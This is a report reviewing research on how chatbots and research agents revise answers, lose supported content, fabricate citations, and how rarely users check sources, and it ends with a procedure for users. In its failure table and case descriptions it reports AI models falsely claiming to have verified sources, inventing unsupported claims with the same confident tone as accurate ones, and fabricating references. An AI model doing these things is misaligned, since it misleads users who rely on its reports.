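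Huang argues that a second attempt generally helps only if the model has information it lacked the first time. One method he reviews, Chain-of-Verification, has the model write questions about its draft and answer them separately. This reduces the influence of the draft's wording on the answers, but they still come from the same model's memory. In *GhostCite*, models asked which references were valid did worse than guessing, even with web search available.

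Self-correction works much better with a tool that supplies new information. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models a program that tests whether a link works and, if it doesn't, looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The models answered 435 questions and could correct their own links. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

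A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the same tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still dead. The tool also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the three larger models' links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits. It tests only whether a page exists, so it would pass a working link to a page that doesn't support the claim.

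### What revision does to the rest of a report

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark called Mr Dre in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* to test how well research agents revise their reports. Five agents wrote reports on 266 questions. Each question came with an expert-written checklist of points that a good report should cover, and GPT-4.1-mini gave each point 0, 0.5 or 1. The agents then received one of three kinds of feedback:

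- **Content:** a simulated user asks for one missing point from the checklist.
- **Format:** a simulated user asks for a change in presentation, such as a short summary at the top.
- **Reflection:** the message is only "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

Two scores measure the result:

incorporation rate = requested points fully covered after revision / requested points

break rate = previously covered points whose score fell / previously covered points

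For format feedback, a model judges whether the agent made the requested change. Suppose a report covers 12 points and the user asks for another. If the new version adds it but loses three of the original 12, leaving 10 points instead of 13, the incorporation rate is 100% and the break rate is 3/12, or 25%.

| Agent | Content: requests met | Content: break rate | Format: requests met | Format: break rate | Reflection: break rate |
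|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | 98.5% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 92.6% | 34.3% | 85.5% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain | 93.0% | 38.6% | 91.1% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi | 90.2% | 31.5% | 94.3% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 94.9% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

The agents made more than 90% of the requested changes in nearly every case. But they also damaged between 16% (DR Tulu) and 28% (Perplexity) of what their reports had covered before, averaged over the three kinds of feedback. In one example, a user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the company Palantir, and the new version lost a whole paragraph.

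Citations also got worse. Chen and colleagues measure "citation faithfulness", which here means the share of cited claims that their sources support, not whether the model drew on those sources. When Perplexity's agent was told only to reflect and revise, this score fell by 56 to 67 percentage points, depending on the set of questions, mainly because 68% of its revised reports had no citations. The table shows the average number of supported claims per report for the four agents trained or built to cite.

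| Agent | Original | After content feedback | After format feedback | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 20.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 | 16.1 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 96.4 | 67.0 | 42.4 | 9.4 |
| LangChain | 27.3 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 29.0 |
| DR Tulu | 43.0 | 42.4 | 44.8 | 41.4 |

OpenAI's agent lost almost half of its supported claims after being asked to add one point. Perplexity's agent still made about 123 claims per report after reflecting, but only about 25 had a citation. If the user then asked it to delete everything uncited, it would remove about four-fifths of the claims, including many that had good sources one message earlier.

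Further rounds can undo earlier corrections. By the fourth version, Perplexity's agent still met 66% of all the content requests it had received, down from 90% in the second. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports similar damage in longer editing jobs, where Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions. In Mr Dre, agents did less damage when one message contained several requests.

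Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on the OpenAI agent and DR Tulu. Turning the user's feedback into a step-by-step edit plan lowered the OpenAI agent's break rate after content feedback from 29.6% to 16.1%, and giving the revision to a separate model lowered it to 10.7%. But the agent's citation faithfulness fell further with these remedies than without them. A stronger OpenAI agent, based on o3, also damaged 19.1% of earlier content in a test on 10 questions.

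The agents are now old, and newer ones may do better. The scores also depend on GPT-4.1-mini's judgements, although two of the researchers agreed with about 96% of them in a sample of 60.

Mr Dre didn't test requests to remove unsourced claims. Some checklist points describe unwanted content, such as misinformation, so a simulated user may occasionally have asked for a deletion, but Chen and colleagues don't report those cases separately. No published study appears to measure what chatbots do when a user asks them to cut everything without a good source, so the evidence has to come from related tasks.

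### Making a cut and choosing what to cut

A model may correctly identify what to remove and still fail to remove it. The closest test of this uses computer code. In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to make 200 edits that programmers had originally made only by deleting lines. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 79% of tasks and the worst in 18%. For ten of the twelve models, the most common failure was leaving in some of the code that should have been deleted.

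The researchers then gave GPT-5.6 Sol the exact lines to delete. It still failed 19.5% of the tasks, now mostly because it deleted too much or added something. The researchers had picked the 200 hardest edits from about 79,000, so these rates overstate how often simple deletions fail. Small leftovers also matter less in prose than in code, where they might break the program.

Strong models revise text very well when software lists exactly what is still wrong. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on revising texts to meet strict rules, such as a precise word count with certain phrases kept, or a ban on particular words. After each attempt, software listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for a very small Qwen model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%.

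When models failed, they often returned an exact copy of an earlier attempt. Removing the earlier messages changed how often they stopped repeating themselves but didn't reliably improve the final result, so starting a new chat may not help.

The results suggest that the strongest models have less trouble following a precise list of cuts than producing a correct one. A word count has one right value that software can compute, but deciding whether a police report supports a claim about why injuries fell takes judgement. A user who types a one-line request gives the model no list, so the model has to decide what to cut.

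Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models reconsider their answers without any new evidence. The second attempt lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic problems and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

Zhang separates two rates. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. If a is the share of answers that were right at the start,

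change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate.

Llama 3.1 70B answered 89.3% of the reading questions correctly at first. It then corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy still fell by 1.1 points because the model started with far more right answers than wrong ones, so it corrected 122 answers but made 159 wrong. Similarly, a chatbot asked to cut weak claims from a mostly well-sourced answer can remove more good claims than weak ones, even if it cuts only a small share of the good ones.

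The wording of the request also mattered. Zhang tried five instructions on 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy on the reading questions. A neutral instruction did the least harm, while forceful instructions to change the answer spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. By analogy, adding "be ruthless" to a removal request may be a bad idea, though nobody seems to have tested that. The models were open and mostly older, and their answers were short, so Zhang's rates shouldn't be applied to current chatbots.

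### Failures to look for

The table shows what the likely failures would look like in the Marrowick answer. "Documented" means researchers have observed the failure in AI revisions of reports, though not after a request to remove unsourced text.

| Failure | What the user would see | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supported text disappears | Sentence A is gone, although the official report supports it | Documented by Chen and colleagues |
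| A claim stays but loses its citation | Sentence A no longer has a link | Documented by Chen and colleagues |
| A weak claim stays in a new form | D becomes "Residents reportedly welcomed the change" | Inferred from code, where Ebrahimi and colleagues observed it |
| A weak claim gets a new citation | C now cites "council minutes" that the model never opened | Inferred from tests of references written from memory |
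| The chatbot reports a check it didn't make | "I have verified all remaining sources" | Inferred |

The inference about rewording is based on Ebrahimi and colleagues' findings about code. In 29.0% of solutions that passed a standard set of tests, the model had kept code that the human programmer removed and added a condition or a detour around it. Adding a vague qualifier such as "reportedly" could similarly leave an unsupported claim in place. Liao and colleagues found that models add many needless qualifications when asked to check claims, which makes this more likely.

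A chatbot asked to make the cuts may also add new citations, because chatbots readily produce references. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, the base version of the OLMo-2 model, which has only learned to predict text, gave a citation in 5.3% of its responses, compared with 76% for the version trained to follow instructions. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), Zhao, Tang and Qian asked four older models to supply references for 144 claims from memory, and could confirm fewer than half of each model's references in databases. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4% without web search. A chatbot that does search is much less likely to invent a document, but it can still cite a real one that doesn't support the claim.

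A false report of checking is the hardest failure to notice, because it looks the same as a true one. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a related case, in which Claude Fable 5 helped a researcher with a paper. The model produced accurate tables from the result files, but it also made three unsupported claims about the study, including a false description of what one program did. The researcher noticed inconsistencies, challenged the model and checked the source documents. The model then admitted that it had made these things up. This is only one case, but the model used the same tone for the unsupported claims as for the accurate tables, so the researcher needed the documents to tell them apart.

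The grading instructions in *Features as Rewards* (2026) don't require a model to replace a fact it retracts. If the model does add a new factual claim, the grader has to verify that too.

### How often readers check

Any of these failures matters less if readers open the sources, but they don't often do so. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions in March 2024. The answers were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Some people saw citations to relevant web pages, and others saw citations to pages the researchers had picked at random from earlier questions.

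Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and more than half of the people who saw citations never checked any.

Even that figure overstates how often people checked, because moving the mouse over the number to see the page's address counted as a check, even if they never read the page. People also had little reason to check, since nothing depended on the answers. Those who did check reported lower trust, but the experiment can't show whether checking lowered their trust or they checked because they were already doubtful.

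People describe themselves as more careful. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in May 2025. Of these, 947 said they verify answers at least sometimes but not always, 14 said they always do, and 39 said they never do. Searching online and reviewing the chatbot's own sources were among the most common methods. The two results are compatible, because someone who checks one answer in ten does verify "sometimes".

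Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, physics or medicine. Half of the answer versions were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose for a blood pressure drug that was five times too high. The screenshots had source icons, a statement of the chatbot's confidence, both, or neither.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 and of wrong answers at 3.63. Source icons and confidence labels had only small effects on these ratings, and their effects on trust disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The participants couldn't click on anything, so the experiment didn't measure how much opening a source would help. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on an answer.

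They also cite research in which removing incorrect information from answers increased trust. A user who has just asked for weak claims to be cut may therefore trust what remains too readily, especially if every sentence has a link.

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young chatbot users. Participants admitted they skip sources when they are in a hurry. They liked designs that showed the relevant excerpt next to the claim, because they didn't have to search a whole page for it.

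### A procedure for users

In the procedure below, the model proposes cuts first, so that the user can inspect them before it changes anything. Nobody has tested the procedure as a whole, but each step guards against a failure described above.

**1. Save the original answer.** Without it, there is nothing to compare the new version with.

**2. Ask for a list before asking for cuts.** The request should state what counts as authoritative and require the model to open the pages again. For example:

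> Open every source you cited. Then list each claim in your answer with its source, the type of source, and a word-for-word quote that supports every part of the claim. Mark any page you could not open. I accept only official statistics and peer-reviewed research. Do not rewrite the answer yet.

If the chatbot shows its searches, the user can see whether it opened any pages. Asking for this list one section at a time keeps it short enough to read.

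**3. Searching for the quotes.** The user can check whether a quote appears on the page by searching for a few of its words in the browser. The user then has to compare the quote with the claim, since an accurate quote may cover only half of it. If a quote is missing or incomplete, the user can usefully ask for a better one before deleting the claim. In the clinical guideline test by Zhang and colleagues, most of the evidence missing from Claude Opus 5's quotes was in the text it had read. If a link is dead, the Wayback Machine may have a copy of the page.

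**4. The user can make the cuts by hand or in one message.** Deleting sentences in a text editor leaves the others intact. If there are too many to delete by hand, the user can send the model the full list and tell it to copy everything else unchanged. This is safer than requesting the cuts over several rounds.

**5. The user compares the versions.** Most word processors can mark the differences between two documents. Each deletion should match the list, and no sentence outside the list should have changed. The user should check any new citation, qualifier or fact as they would in a first draft. They should also read the remaining text from start to finish, in case a cut removed a name or a limitation that a later sentence depends on.

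**6. Checking a sample.** The user should check every claim that a decision depends on, then a random sample of the others. For 30 remaining claims, the table shows the chance that a random sample includes at least one unsupported claim.

| Unsupported claims among the 30 | 5 claims checked | 10 claims checked |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 70% | 93% |
| 3 | 43% | 72% |
| 1 | 17% | 33% |

If all ten claims in a sample are supported, it is unlikely that a fifth of the text is unsupported, but a sample of that size would miss a single unsupported claim two times out of three. If the sample contains an unsupported claim, the model's list was unreliable, and the user should check the remaining claims too or leave them out.
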